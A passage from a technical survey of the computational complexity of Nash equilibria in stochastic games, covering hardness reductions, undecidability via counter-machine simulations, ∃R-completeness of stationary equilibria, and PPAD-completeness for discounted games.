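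A small amount of memory solves the problem. Suppose the players take turns quitting with probability 1/2, with player 1 in round 1, player 2 in round 2, player 3 in round 3, then player 1 again, and so on. This is an exact equilibrium with payoffs of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and each player only needs a clock with three positions.

Equilibria always exist when every player has a safety objective. Chatterjee and colleagues show that these games have ε-Nash equilibria whose probabilities need only polynomially many digits.

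### Asking for payoffs

An earlier report version of the 2004 paper also includes a hardness result that the published abstract leaves out. Given a required payoff for each player, it is NP-hard to decide whether a reachability game has a memoryless ε-Nash equilibrium that meets all the requirements. This result doesn't depend on the existence theorem.

A short reduction from 3-SAT shows why it holds. For each variable, the game has a state in which one player, the chooser, moves to either a "true" state or a "false" state for that variable. Both lead to the state for the next variable. After the last variable, play enters a final state, the chooser's target. Each clause has its own player, who never moves and whose targets are the three states that each make the clause true. For the clause "x or not y or z", the targets are "x true", "y false" and "z true".

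The chooser always reaches the final state and no other player has a choice, so every strategy of the chooser gives an exact equilibrium. One of these equilibria gives every clause player a payoff of 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the chooser can play it. Conversely, if every clause player gets 1, every assignment that the chooser plays with positive probability satisfies every clause.

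For example, three variables give eight clauses that contain each variable once, either plain or negated. Every assignment violates exactly one of these clauses, so the payoffs of the eight clause players always add up to 7. The chooser can give each clause player 7/8 by tossing a fair coin for each variable, and no strategy gives all of them more. If we drop the clause "not x or not y or not z", the chooser can set every variable to true and give the remaining seven players 1 each.

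The problem remains NP-hard even if each payoff may fall short by 0.1. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which at most slightly over 7/8 of the clauses can be satisfied at once. In the second case, the clause players' average payoff is at most slightly over 7/8, so some clause player gets less than 0.9. The reduction's weakness is that it needs one player per clause.

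### Why guess and check fails

The published abstract also states that the payoffs of some memoryless ε-Nash equilibrium can be approximated within ε in NP. This upper bound is compatible with the hardness result because any such equilibrium is acceptable, whatever its payoffs.

The natural way to prove such a bound is to guess a memoryless profile and check it. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces a Markov decision process, and linear programming finds the best reply in polynomial time. The profile also has to be short enough to write down, so the 2004 paper used distributions that pick uniformly from a list of actions with repeats. For example, an action that appears 3 times in a list of 100 has probability 0.03.

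*Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, by Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, reports that the 2004 paper originally claimed an algorithm in both NP and coNP, but that its proof was wrong about how much payoffs can change when the strategies change slightly. It then shows that no method based on writing out strategies in this way can work in general.

Purgatory is a stack of n snowball games, each with its own guard and snowball, and the runner has to pass every guard in turn. The runner gets to the next guard by running while the guard waits or hiding while the guard throws. Running while the guard throws loses the game, and hiding while the guard waits sends the runner back to the first guard.

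To win with probability 1 − ε, the runner must run at the last guard with probability at most ε, because that guard might always throw. If the second-to-last guard always throws and the last guard always waits, then on each visit to the second-to-last guard, the runner loses with the probability that it runs there and wins with about the probability that it runs at the last guard. The probability of running at the second-to-last guard must therefore be at most about ε times the probability of running at the last, or about ε². The limit is about ε⁴ one guard further back and then ε⁸, with the exponent doubling at each guard.

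To win with probability 3/4 against seven guards, the runner must use some probability below 10⁻³³. At one round per day, the game is expected to last at least 10²⁵ years. Even a runner who remembers the guards' past moves needs tiny probabilities. By contrast, a runner who flips a fair coin each day wins within a week with probability 1/128.

With 40 guards and ε = 0.1, the smallest probability has more than 500 billion decimal places. Any algorithm that writes out near-optimal strategies as fractions, decimals or lists of actions therefore needs exponential space in the worst case.

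Every strategy is optimal for the guards in Purgatory, but not in the Purgatory Duel of Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, where a fair coin decides before each attempt which player runs and which one guards. If the game never ends, the player with the safety objective wins. Near-optimal play requires both players to use doubly exponentially small probabilities, such as 1/2^(2^n). Written-out strategies are therefore too long to serve as short proofs that the value is high, as NP would need, or low, as coNP would need.

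### Writing only the exponent

A tiny probability can have a short description. Writing 10 to the power of minus 500 billion as a decimal takes half a trillion places, but its exponent has only 12 digits. Computers use this idea in floating-point numbers, which store a few leading digits and an exponent.

Rounding a probability to floating-point form changes it by only a small factor, and the chance of reaching a target is sensitive to that factor, not to the absolute change. In the snowball game against a guard who never throws, a runner who runs with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ still gets home with probability 1. Changing that probability by 1% makes no difference, but rounding it to zero leaves the runner behind the wall forever. By a theorem of Solan, if every transition probability in a random process with n states changes by a factor of at most 1 + δ, the chance of reaching a target changes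 by at most 4nδ.

Frederiksen and Miltersen used this method in 2013 to approximate the value of two-player zero-sum concurrent reachability games. Their algorithm places the problem in FNP^NP, the class of search problems solvable by guessing a short answer and checking it with a subroutine that solves any NP problem in one step. Because of the subroutine, this bound is weaker than the NP bound from 2004.

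### Turn-based games with approximate payoffs

*ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-Player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to turn-based games with any number of players. Each vertex is controlled by a player or by chance. Each terminal vertex gives every player a payoff between 0 and 1, and a play that never ends gives every player 0. All strategies are stationary.

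Deciding whether such a game has an exact equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges is ∃R-complete, so they study an approximate version. Suppose player 1 must get at least 1/2, and ε = 0.01. The algorithm must answer yes if some exact equilibrium gives player 1 at least 1/2, and no if every 0.01-Nash equilibrium gives player 1 less than 0.49. Either answer is acceptable in all other cases, which makes this a promise problem.

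The algorithm relies on a lower bound for the nonzero probabilities. Asadi and colleagues start from the polynomial system that describes a stationary equilibrium. For each nonzero probability p, they add an unknown g with the equation g · p = 1. A theorem of Basu, Pollack and Roy then guarantees that if the system has a solution, it has one in which every unknown is at most doubly exponentially large. In that solution, p = 1/g is at least inverse doubly exponential, so an exponent of polynomial length is enough to write p in floating-point form.

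The algorithm guesses a rounded profile and computes the payoffs approximately. For each player, it then checks whether some other strategy would give that player a noticeably higher payoff. It can quickly evaluate any single positional reply, but there may be exponentially many, so it uses the NP subroutine to search for a better one. This puts the search problem in FNP^NP.

Probabilities this small do occur in exact equilibria. Asadi and colleagues construct a five-player game with a chain of n stages, each governed by a probability αᵢ. In every stationary equilibrium that gives a particular player a payoff of 1, α₀ is 1/2 and each later αᵢ is the square of the one before it, because one player must be indifferent between a move worth αᵢ and a move worth αᵢ₋₁². The other players enforce this pattern, because someone could gain by leaving for a side game if any probability were too high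 or too low. The probabilities are therefore 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, and after ten squarings the value is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸.

An approximate equilibrium of the same game doesn't need probabilities below 1/256. If the players replace these with zero and keep the rest, only one player can gain by deviating, and the gain is less than 0.00001.

Asadi and colleagues conjecture that whenever a turn-based game has a stationary ε-Nash equilibrium with the required payoffs, it has one whose probabilities are short when written out in full. If so, the plain guess-and-check method would work and the promise problem would be in NP. Purgatory shows that tiny probabilities are sometimes needed even when small errors are allowed, but it doesn't refute the conjecture because its players move simultaneously.

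### A hard game for two players

Asadi and colleagues also prove that the promise problem is NP-hard. The proof in the conference version needs an unlimited number of players, but the one in the full version needs only two. The reduction is again from 3-SAT, and it requires a payoff of 1 for player 1 and 1/2 for player 2.

The game has a vertex for each literal, where player 2 can stop or continue. If player 2 stops, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0. If player 2 continues, player 1 decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. The game also has a vertex for each clause, where player 2 can either stop, so that player 2 gets 1 and player 1 gets 0, or move to the vertex for one of the clause's three literals.

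Since player 1 must get 1, play can never reach an ending where player 1 gets less. Each literal is therefore worth 1 to player 2 if player 2 continues there and 0 if player 2 stops, and the literals worth 1 count as true. Player 1's threat to give both players 0 keeps player 2 from continuing at a false literal. The threat doesn't lower player 1's payoff, because play never reaches the point where player 1 would carry it out.

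The game begins with a chance move. For two variables x and y, its probabilities are:

| Where the play goes | Probability | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1/4 | 1 if true |
| not x | 1/4 | 1 if true |
| y | 1/8 | 1 if true |
| not y | 1/8 | 1 if true |
| A random clause | 1/8 | 1 |
| An ending that pays only player 1 | 1/8 | 0 |

Player 2 always gets 1 from a clause, because stopping there guarantees it. The total is 1/2 only if exactly one of x and "not x" is true and exactly one of y and "not y" is true, which gives 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8. So the true literals form a proper assignment. If a clause had no true literal, player 2 would stop there, and player 1 would get less than 1. The required payoffs are therefore possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

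The proof only works for very small errors. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, ε has to be below 10⁻¹⁹. The game with one player per clause is also turn-based and remains hard with errors of 0.1, so the promise problem is hard at realistic precision when there are many players. Neither reduction shows whether the problem is hard for two players and a fixed ε.

### Limited memory and limited information

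*Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke, 2024) studies what players can achieve when each has a fixed number of memory modes. A strategy with one mode is memoryless. For small ε, the ring game has an ε-Nash equilibrium if each player has three modes, the number its clock needs, but not if each has only one.

Their model also allows partial information. In each round, players see only a signal, which may or may not reveal the state and the other players' actions. Payoffs are long-run average rewards, with reachability as a special case. The equilibrium condition covers only deviations within the memory limit, so a player might still gain by switching to a strategy that uses more memory.

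Bose and colleagues prove two upper bounds for any fixed number of players. Deciding whether an ε-Nash equilibrium exists within the memory limits is in PSPACE, including the exact case ε = 0. Finding one is in FNP^NP for ε > 0, provided that one with an error below ε/3 exists. Unlike Asadi and colleagues, they set no requirements on the payoffs, but they don't let the number of players grow with the input.

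To evaluate a fixed profile, the algorithm simplifies the resulting random process one state at a time. When it removes a state, it replaces every two-step path through that state with a direct step of the same probability, and adjusts the expected reward and duration to match. If a state can lead back to itself, the algorithm first removes the loop and rescales the other steps out of that state. A process with N states takes at most 2N operations, after which the long-run averages can be read off directly. Floating-point numbers again keep the representations of tiny probabilities short.

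With partial information, even approximating a single memoryless player's best payoff is NP-hard. In the reduction from 3-SAT, chance secretly picks one clause. The player then assigns a truth value to one variable per round, seeing only the round number, and wins if the assignment satisfies the clause. Winning would be easy if the player could see the clause, but without seeing it, the player's best chance is the largest fraction of clauses that any assignment satisfies. For example, this is 7/8 for all eight clauses on three variables, and 1 if one clause is removed. Deciding whether the best chance is 1 or at most 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of clauses, is as hard as 3-SAT.

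Finding near-optimal strategies without a memory limit is undecidable, even for one player who receives the same signal in every round. A memory limit makes the problem decidable but can lower what the players can achieve. In the Big Match, a well-known game where both players see everything, finite-memory strategies can do much worse than those with unlimited memory. But the method of Bose and colleagues also approximates the ordinary value of two-player zero-sum concurrent games with long-run average rewards in FNP^NP, even when near-optimal play requires infinite memory.

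## Exact equilibria with required payoffs in turn-based multiplayer games

Even in turn-based games, some questions about equilibria are undecidable when the equilibria must be exact and players may use unlimited memory. Ummels and Wojtczak proved this for simple stochastic multiplayer games, which extend Condon's model to any number of players. These games work like the turn-based games that Asadi and colleagues study, except that each terminal vertex lists the players who win there, and a player's payoff is the probability of winning. A terminal vertex can also give a player a fraction such as 1/3, which stands for a final chance move that the player wins with that probability.

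The name of the model varies. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, calls the multiplayer games "simple stochastic games", which is Condon's name for the two-player version. *Finding equilibria* (2025) uses "quantitative simple stochastic games". The undecidability results in these two works are for games with many players, so they don't conflict with the polynomial-time algorithm for Condon's games.

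### Threats and unwanted equilibria

Every simple stochastic multiplayer game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, but it may give the players poor payoffs. In Brice's example, two people take turns to sign a document, and both earn money if both sign. If both plan never to sign, neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this is an equilibrium in which both earn nothing. An algorithm that finds some equilibrium could return this one, so Ummels and Wojtczak ask for equilibria with particular payoffs.

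Threats determine which payoffs an equilibrium can have. A player's value at a vertex is the payoff they can secure there when all the others team up against them. In any equilibrium, each player must expect at least this value at every point that play can reach, because otherwise they would switch to a strategy that secures it. Conversely, players can turn any pure profile that meets this condition into an equilibrium with the same outcome by threatening to team up against anyone who deviates and hold them to their value.

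The 2004 existence proof by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński used threats too, but it assumed that any optimal strategies would work. Ummels and Wojtczak refute this with a small game. Player 0 can stop, so that both players lose, or pass the move to player 1, who then chooses whether player 0 wins alone or both players win. At the start, player 1's value is 0 because player 0 can stop. Every strategy of player 1 is therefore optimal, including the one that lets player 0 win alone. But player 1 can win once it has the move, so player 0 doesn't win alone in any equilibrium. Ummels and Wojtczak repair the proof by using strategies that stay optimal after every history.

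### A counter stored as a probability

The general problem is to decide, given a game and lower and upper bounds on each player's payoff, whether some equilibrium has payoffs within those bounds. Ummels and Wojtczak show that even a special case is undecidable, namely whether player 0 wins with probability 1 in some equilibrium, regardless of the other players' payoffs. Their first proof, in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009), covered only pure strategies. The 2011 version also covers randomised strategies and uses ten players.

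The game simulates a two-counter machine, as in the later five-player proof by Das and colleagues. Each step of the machine is one stage of the game. As in that proof, a stage leads to each of the two counter tests with probability 1/4 and to the next stage with probability 1/2.

In a test, player 0 again reports a counter's value i by going around a loop i times before leaving through an exit. Here each round ends the game with probability 1/2, whichever counter is being tested, so an honest player 0 reaches the exit with probability c = 1/2^i. A counter at 3, for example, gives c = 1/8. Player 0 wins however the test ends, and so has no reason of their own to report the right number.

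Two pairs of other players watch each counter, one pair on duty in odd stages and the other in even stages. When a stage begins, the two watchers on duty, A and B, can each quit the game. A gets 1/3 by quitting and B gets 1/6, and player 0 loses in either case. If nobody ever quits, the play eventually reaches a test of A and B's counter with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, and exactly one of them wins it. Their chances of winning therefore add up to 1/2, which is the sum of 1/3 and 1/6. If A's chance is below 1/3, A quits, and if it is above 1/3, B's chance is below 1/6 and B quits. Player 0 can be sure of winning only if the chances are exactly 1/3 and 1/6 in every stage.

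The prizes in the tests link these chances to the machine's instructions. Suppose that the machine adds 1 to the counter between the current stage and the next. Let c be the probability of reaching the exit in the current test, and c′ the probability in the next one. A wins the current test with probability 1 − c/4 and the next one with probability c′. Two stages later, which play reaches with probability 1/4, A is on duty again and must again have a chance of 1/3. A's total chance is therefore

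(1/4)(1 − c/4) + (1/8)c′ + (1/4)(1/3)

which equals 1/3 exactly when c′ = c/2. Halving c is the same as adding 1 to the counter. For the other instructions, the game changes A's chance in the next test. It is c′/2 if the counter should stay the same, which forces c′ = c, and c′/4 if the machine subtracts 1, which forces c′ = 2c. If the machine finds the counter at zero, the next test has no loop, and A's chance there is 1/2. The watchers then stay only if c = 1, so the counter really is zero.

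### One increment in numbers

Suppose the counter is at 2, so c = 1/4, and the machine adds 1. A's chance is then 15/64 + c′/8 + 1/12. The table shows what happens when player 0 goes around the loop too few times, the right number of times, or too many times in the next test.

| Rounds in the next test | c′ | A's chance | B's chance | Who quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.333 | 0.167 | Nobody |
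| 2 | 1/4 | 0.349 | 0.151 | B, for 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.326 | 0.174 | A, for 1/3 |

Player 0 can't hide an error by making an opposite one afterwards, because that would change the watchers' chances two stages later, and one of them would then quit. Even if player 0 chooses the number of rounds at random, c′ must still be 1/8, because the watchers care only about c′. Both counters start at zero, so c starts at 1, and the watchers' conditions fix every later value. In any equilibrium where player 0 surely wins, the sequence of probabilities therefore exactly records the machine's run.

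### Why a second player chooses the instructions

When the machine checks a counter, Ummels and Wojtczak have player 1 declare whether it is zero. Before the declaration, the watchers on duty decide whether to quit. If the declaration were random, their chances would therefore be averages over the two continuations, and errors in the two could cancel.

Player 1's payoffs prevent such randomising. Player 1 wins a test only if it follows a declaration of "zero" about the tested counter or takes place in the first stage. If play continued with positive probability after both declarations, "zero" would give player 1 at least 1/4, the chance that the next stage tests this counter. "Not zero" would give at most 1/6, provided the machine never finds a counter at zero twice in a row, which the proof can assume. Player 1 would therefore always declare "zero". A false declaration of "zero" doesn't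 help player 1 either, because the watchers respond by quitting and player 1 gets 0. With pure strategies there is no randomising to prevent, so player 0 can take over player 1's role, and nine players are enough.

If the machine halts, the game has a positive chance of reaching a dead end where player 0 loses. If the machine runs forever, honest play is an equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1. Such an equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the machine never halts. No procedure can confirm that a machine runs forever in every case where it does, so none can even confirm every "yes" answer to the equilibrium question.

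*Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* points out that the game in this proof always ends with probability 1, so the problem is undecidable for stopping games too. For stopping games, an approximate version with error ε can be solved in exponential time. Without chance moves, the exact problem remains undecidable if players can randomise, but is decidable in polynomial space if all strategies are pure.

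### Restricting the strategies

The difficulty of the question about player 0 depends on which strategies the players may use. The last column gives the smallest number of players for which the works discussed here prove hardness.

| Strategies allowed | Does some equilibrium let player 0 surely win? | Players needed for hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Undecidable | 10, or 5 if pure |
| Finite memory | Undecidable | 14, or 5 if pure |
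| Stationary | ∃R-complete | 8 |
| Positional | NP-complete | 3 |

The kind of strategy allowed can affect whether a particular game has an equilibrium with the required payoffs, as well as how hard it is to find one. Ummels and Wojtczak give a three-player game in which player 0 must randomise to win in equilibrium. Player 1 and then player 2 can each quit for a payoff of 1/2, which makes player 0 lose. If both stay, player 0 wins and chooses which of them also wins. If player 0 chooses by tossing a fair coin, each of them expects 1/2, so both are willing to stay. If player 0 uses a pure strategy, one of them would get nothing by staying and would quit.

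Another of their games requires memory. Player 0 wins if players 1 and 2 both let the play pass. Either of them can instead send it to a vertex where player 0 has to make one of the two win. To deter both, player 0 must make player 2 win if player 1 sent the play there, and player 1 win if player 2 did. A stationary strategy plays the same way in both cases, so at least one of players 1 and 2 gains by sending the play there.

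Some equilibria need unlimited memory. For example, if a machine adds 1 to the same counter forever, c must be 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in the stages of the corresponding game. Player 0 can surely win in an equilibrium with unlimited memory, but players with finite memory can't produce this infinite sequence because they can produce only finitely many different values of c.

For pure finite-memory strategies, an algorithm can at least confirm every "yes" answer by listing all profiles and checking them one at a time. A proof based on machines that run forever would contradict this, so Ummels and Wojtczak use machines that halt. They also add a third counter that keeps increasing, which Das and colleagues later used too. Four players monitor this counter, bringing the total number of players to 14.

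### Positional strategies

The positional problem is in NP because a positional profile lists one move per vertex, so an algorithm can guess a profile and check it. To prove NP-hardness, Ummels and Wojtczak turn a formula into a two-player game, much as Asadi and colleagues later did. The equilibrium must give player 0 a payoff of 1 and player 1 a payoff of 1/2.

Adding a third player, who wins exactly when player 1 loses, makes it possible to replace these requirements with the single condition that player 0 surely wins. Before the game begins, player 1 and the new player can each quit for a payoff of 1/2, and if either quits, player 0 loses. Since their payoffs from playing add up to 1, both stay only if each gets exactly 1/2.

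In *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, Hansen and Sølvsten (2020) describe a simpler game that shows why required payoffs are hard to meet. It is a variant of a construction by Littman and colleagues. Chance picks one of several items. Player 1 can give it to player 2 or decline, and if player 1 declines, player 2 can give it to player 1 or throw it away. Neither player can keep an item, so each is willing to give items away if the other gives nothing in return.

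Suppose the items are worth 1, 2 and 3, and each player must get an average payoff of 1. These payoffs add up to the average value of an item, so nobody can throw anything away. In equilibrium, each item then goes to one player with certainty, because player 1 would never give away an item that player 2 might hand over. One solution gives the item worth 3 to player 1 and the other two to player 2. Items worth 1, 2 and 4 can't be split equally, so no equilibrium gives both players the same payoff without waste. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums is NP-complete, so the equilibrium question is NP-hard even for two players on a tree-shaped graph.

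### Stationary strategies and square roots

Stationary strategies are harder to guess because their probabilities can be any real numbers. Ummels and Wojtczak show that the problem is in PSPACE with an algorithm that guesses only which moves have positive probability. It then sets up polynomial equations and inequalities whose unknowns are the probabilities, the payoffs and the best payoffs from deviating. Without the guess, loops could leave the payoffs undetermined. The guess shows which vertices can reach a winning end, so the algorithm can set the payoffs at the others to zero, and the remaining equations have a unique solution for the payoffs.

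They also show that the problem is at least as hard as SqrtSum, which asks whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at least k, for given whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k. Nobody has proved that polynomially many digits are always enough to compare the sum with k. SqrtSum is in PSPACE, but whether it is in the polynomial hierarchy has been open since the 1970s. The hierarchy is the family of classes built up from NP by adding NP subroutines. A proof that the stationary problem is in NP would answer this question by putting SqrtSum in NP too.

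The reduction uses a four-player game that turns a probability p into its square root:

- Player 1 can quit for a payoff of 1/2, which makes player 0 lose.
- If player 1 stays, the game ends with probability p. Player 3 then wins, and player 1 gets 1/2.
- Otherwise, player 0 either ends the game with a win for player 1, or continues with probability x.
- If player 0 continues, player 2 faces the same situation. If player 0 continues again, the play returns to player 1.

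Player 0 wins unless someone quits. A larger x gives player 3 more chances to win but is worse for players 1 and 2, who stay only if 1 − 2x + (1 − p)x² is at least 0. The largest possible x is therefore 1/(1 + √p), and player 3 then wins with probability exactly √p. For p = 1/2, x is about 0.586 and player 3's payoff is about 0.707.

To decide whether √2 + √3 is at least 3, the reduction takes two copies of this game, with p = 2/25 and p = 3/25. The best payoffs for player 3 in these copies are √2/5 ≈ 0.283 and √3/5 ≈ 0.346. Player 3 first chooses whether to quit with a payoff of 3/10, which makes player 0 lose. If player 3 stays, chance picks one copy at random, so player 3 gets at most (√2 + √3)/10 ≈ 0.315 on average. Since this is more than 0.3, player 3 is willing to stay, and player 0 can surely win in a stationary equilibrium. If the question is instead whether √2 + √3 is at least 4,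 the payoff for quitting is 0.4 and player 3 always quits.

### From square roots to polynomial systems

Hansen and Sølvsten proved that deciding whether a game has a stationary equilibrium with required payoffs is ∃R-complete, which makes it equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Their new contribution was the proof of hardness, since they observed that Ummels and Wojtczak's earlier proof that the problem is in PSPACE also places it in ∃R.

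Their result holds for seven players even if the graph has no cycles. In such games, we can quickly find an equilibrium by working backwards from the ends, so all of the difficulty comes from the required payoffs.

The reduction starts from quadratic equations in nonnegative unknowns that add up to 1. One example is x²/2 − y² = 0 with x + y = 1. Player 1 has one vertex for each unknown and chooses "yes" with probability equal to that unknown. To produce a product such as xy, player 1 must repeat both choices elsewhere in the game with the same probabilities, so that the probability of two yeses is xy.

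Player 1 might choose "yes" with a different probability the second time, so two other players check each repetition. One gains from a "yes" and the other from a "no", and both can leave for the original vertex. The first leaves if the repeated probability of "yes" is lower than the original one, and the second leaves if it is higher. Player 1 must win whenever play enters this part of the game, which is only possible if neither leaves, so the probabilities have to match. This works because player 1's strategy is stationary. With memory, player 1 could behave differently at the original vertex when play arrives there because one of these players left.

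The last two players enforce the equation x²/2 = y². Let q = x²/2 − y². Averaged over the four products xx, xy, yx and yy, their payoffs are (1 + q)/8 and (1 − q)/8, and each can get 1/8 by leaving. Both therefore stay only if q = 0, and the only solution is x = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 and y = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. If instead x = y = 1/2, then q = −1/8, so the first of the two gets about 0.109 and leaves.

Hansen and Sølvsten add an eighth player and replace the required payoffs with offers to quit, as Ummels and Wojtczak did. This shows that it is also ∃R-complete to decide whether one particular player can surely win. For graphs with cycles, even deciding whether any stationary equilibrium exists is ∃R-complete. They prove this by letting players who get less than the required payoffs move to a game that has no stationary equilibrium.

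The result covers SqrtSum, since √d is the nonnegative solution of x² = d. The older reduction is still useful because it shows that four players are enough to make the problem at least as hard as SqrtSum. On graphs without cycles, the problem is decidable when players can use memory, because the game unfolds into a finite tree with a separate vertex for each history, but Hansen and Sølvsten leave open how hard it is.

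### When every player surely wins or surely loses

The question becomes easy if each player must either win or lose with probability 1. Ummels and Wojtczak (2009) proved in *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* that this version is decidable, when the general problem with randomised strategies was still open. For simple stochastic multiplayer games, this version can be solved in polynomial time.

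The algorithm takes a list of intended winners and losers. For each intended loser, it deletes every vertex from which that player could win with positive probability against everyone else. It then treats all the players as one and checks whether this single player can produce the intended result with probability 1 in the remaining graph.

The tiny game that refuted the 2004 proof illustrates the algorithm. If player 0 should win alone, the algorithm deletes player 1's vertex, because player 1 must lose but could win from there. Player 0 can then no longer win. If both players should lose, player 0 could still win from the starting vertex, because both results that player 1 could choose include a win for player 0. The algorithm therefore deletes the starting vertex and answers no. If both should win, the algorithm deletes nothing and answers yes.

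The method is correct because no player gains by deviating. The intended winners can't improve on a certain win, and the intended losers never reach a vertex where they could force a win, so the others can hold them to 0 if they deviate. The players need only enough memory to coordinate the intended result and remember who deviated, so pure finite-memory strategies always suffice, unlike in the game with the endlessly growing counter.

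The undecidability proof doesn't apply here because the players who check its counters must win with probabilities of exactly 1/3 and 1/6 to detect errors. Unlike a question that fixes everyone's result, the question of whether player 0 can surely win allows the other players to have fractional payoffs, which are enough to simulate a computer.

### Players who don't care about averages

Brice's thesis confirms that the problem is undecidable if players maximise their expected payoff, both for Nash equilibria and for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the players' plans must remain an equilibrium after every possible history. It then studies players with other attitudes to risk. For example, a lottery that loses €100 with probability 99/100 and wins €10,000 with probability 1/100 has an expected value of €1. An extreme pessimist, who looks only at the worst possible result, values it at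 −€100, while an extreme optimist values it at €10,000.

Extreme pessimists and extreme optimists care about which results are possible, but not about how likely they are. If every player is one of these two types, deciding whether an equilibrium with required payoffs exists is NP-complete. If all of them are extreme optimists, it takes polynomial time. Such players don't distinguish an exit probability of 1/8 from one of 1/16, so a game with only these players can't use such probabilities to store a counter.

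*Finding equilibria* considers players whose risk parameters can lie anywhere between these extremes, and the problem remains undecidable for pure strategies. For stationary strategies it is NP-hard and at least as hard as SqrtSum, and it is in PSPACE if the parameters are algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients).

*Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* extends the NP-completeness result for extreme players to simultaneous-move games that always end. With expected payoffs, however, simultaneous moves make the problem harder. Hansen and Sølvsten cite a proof by Bouyer, Markey and Stan that it is then undecidable with just three players, even without chance moves. Ummels and Wojtczak thought the problem was plausibly decidable for turn-based games with only two players but left the question open.

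## Stationary equilibria in discounted general-sum games

The difficulty in the previous section came from requiring particular payoffs. Without that requirement, the task in a discounted game is to find any stationary equilibrium, and Fink and Takahashi's theorem guarantees that one exists. Because a solution always exists and an approximate one is easy to check, theorists compare this task with PPAD instead of NP.

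### The hidden fixed point

With 50 states and two actions in each, a player has 2⁵⁰ positional strategies, about a million billion, so rewriting the stochastic game as a one-shot game over them is infeasible. A stationary strategy needs only 50 probabilities, but they depend on each other. In the two-state game with the actions "keep" and "send", player 1's best choice in A depends on how often player 2 sends from B, which should in turn depend on how often player 1 sends from A.

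Deng and colleagues turn this circle into a function that takes a stationary profile and returns an adjusted one. For each player, state and action a, let g(a) be the player's gain from always choosing a in that state while leaving everything else unchanged, or zero if there is no gain. The function replaces the probability p(a) with

(p(a) + g(a)) / (1 + Σ g(b))

where the sum runs over all actions b in that state. Profitable actions become more likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Nash used a function of this kind for one-shot games.

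Suppose both players in the two-state game toss a fair coin. Each player's own state is then worth 3.5 to them, but always keeping would give 4. Keeping has a gain of 0.5 and sending has none, so the function raises the probability of keeping from 1/2 to (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5 = 2/3. At the equilibrium, where player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12, all gains are zero, so the function leaves both strategies unchanged.

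Every equilibrium is therefore a fixed point, and the converse also holds. In any state, the worst action that a player uses with positive probability can't be better than the player's current mix, so its gain is zero. At a fixed point, this action's probability stays the same, which is only possible if the denominator is 1, so all the gains are zero. By a standard fact about Markov decision processes, a player who can't improve by changing the choice in any single state can't improve by changing several at once.

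The function is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. Unlike Shapley's update for zero-sum games, the function isn't guaranteed to bring profiles closer together, so applying it repeatedly may not lead to an equilibrium, and Brouwer's theorem gives no other method for finding one. With n players, S states, at most A actions per player, rewards up to R and discount factor γ, Deng and colleagues show that the function multiplies the distance between two profiles by at most 9nS²A²R/(1−γ)². For the two-state game, this limit is 13,824.

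### Why the problem is in PPAD

A program can find only approximate fixed points, so Deng and colleagues had to show that these are approximate equilibria. If the function changes no probability by more than δ, the gain from changing the choice in one state is at most about √δ times a polynomial factor. If no such change gains more than ε, changing the whole strategy gains at most ε/(1−γ). A fixed point with error proportional to ε² therefore gives an equilibrium with error ε.

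The last step reduces the problem to End of the Line, using a construction by van der Laan and Talman. It cuts the space of profiles into tiny cells and labels each corner according to how the function moves it. A cell with every label at its corners contains an approximate fixed point. Cells that lack one particular label form paths through their shared faces, and a path that starts from a known cell can only end at a fully labelled one. There are exponentially many cells, but a program can quickly find the neighbours of any one of them, as End of the Line requires.

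The input includes the desired precision as a whole number L in binary, and the output must be an equilibrium with error at most 1/L. The allowed error can therefore be exponentially small in the length of the input. For example, an L with 101 binary digits can set it to about 10⁻³⁰. Since PPAD-hardness carries over from one-shot games, finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

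Exact equilibria require a different complexity class because their probabilities may be irrational. That class, FIXP, contains the problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. As Hansen and Nie report, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a discounted game is in FIXP. Etessami and Yannakakis had already shown that the one-shot version is FIXP-complete for three or more players, so the discounted problem with simultaneous moves is also FIXP-complete.

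### Circuits with loops

The one-shot argument doesn't cover turn-based games, since a one-state turn-based game has a single player who picks the best action. It also proves little about larger errors, because PPAD-hardness for two-player one-shot games is known only for errors that shrink as the game grows. For any fixed error, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an approximate equilibrium of these games in quasipolynomial time.

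Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that for some constant ε > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find a stationary ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player turn-based stochastic game with discount factor 1/2. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved a similar result for games in which the number of players grows with the input.

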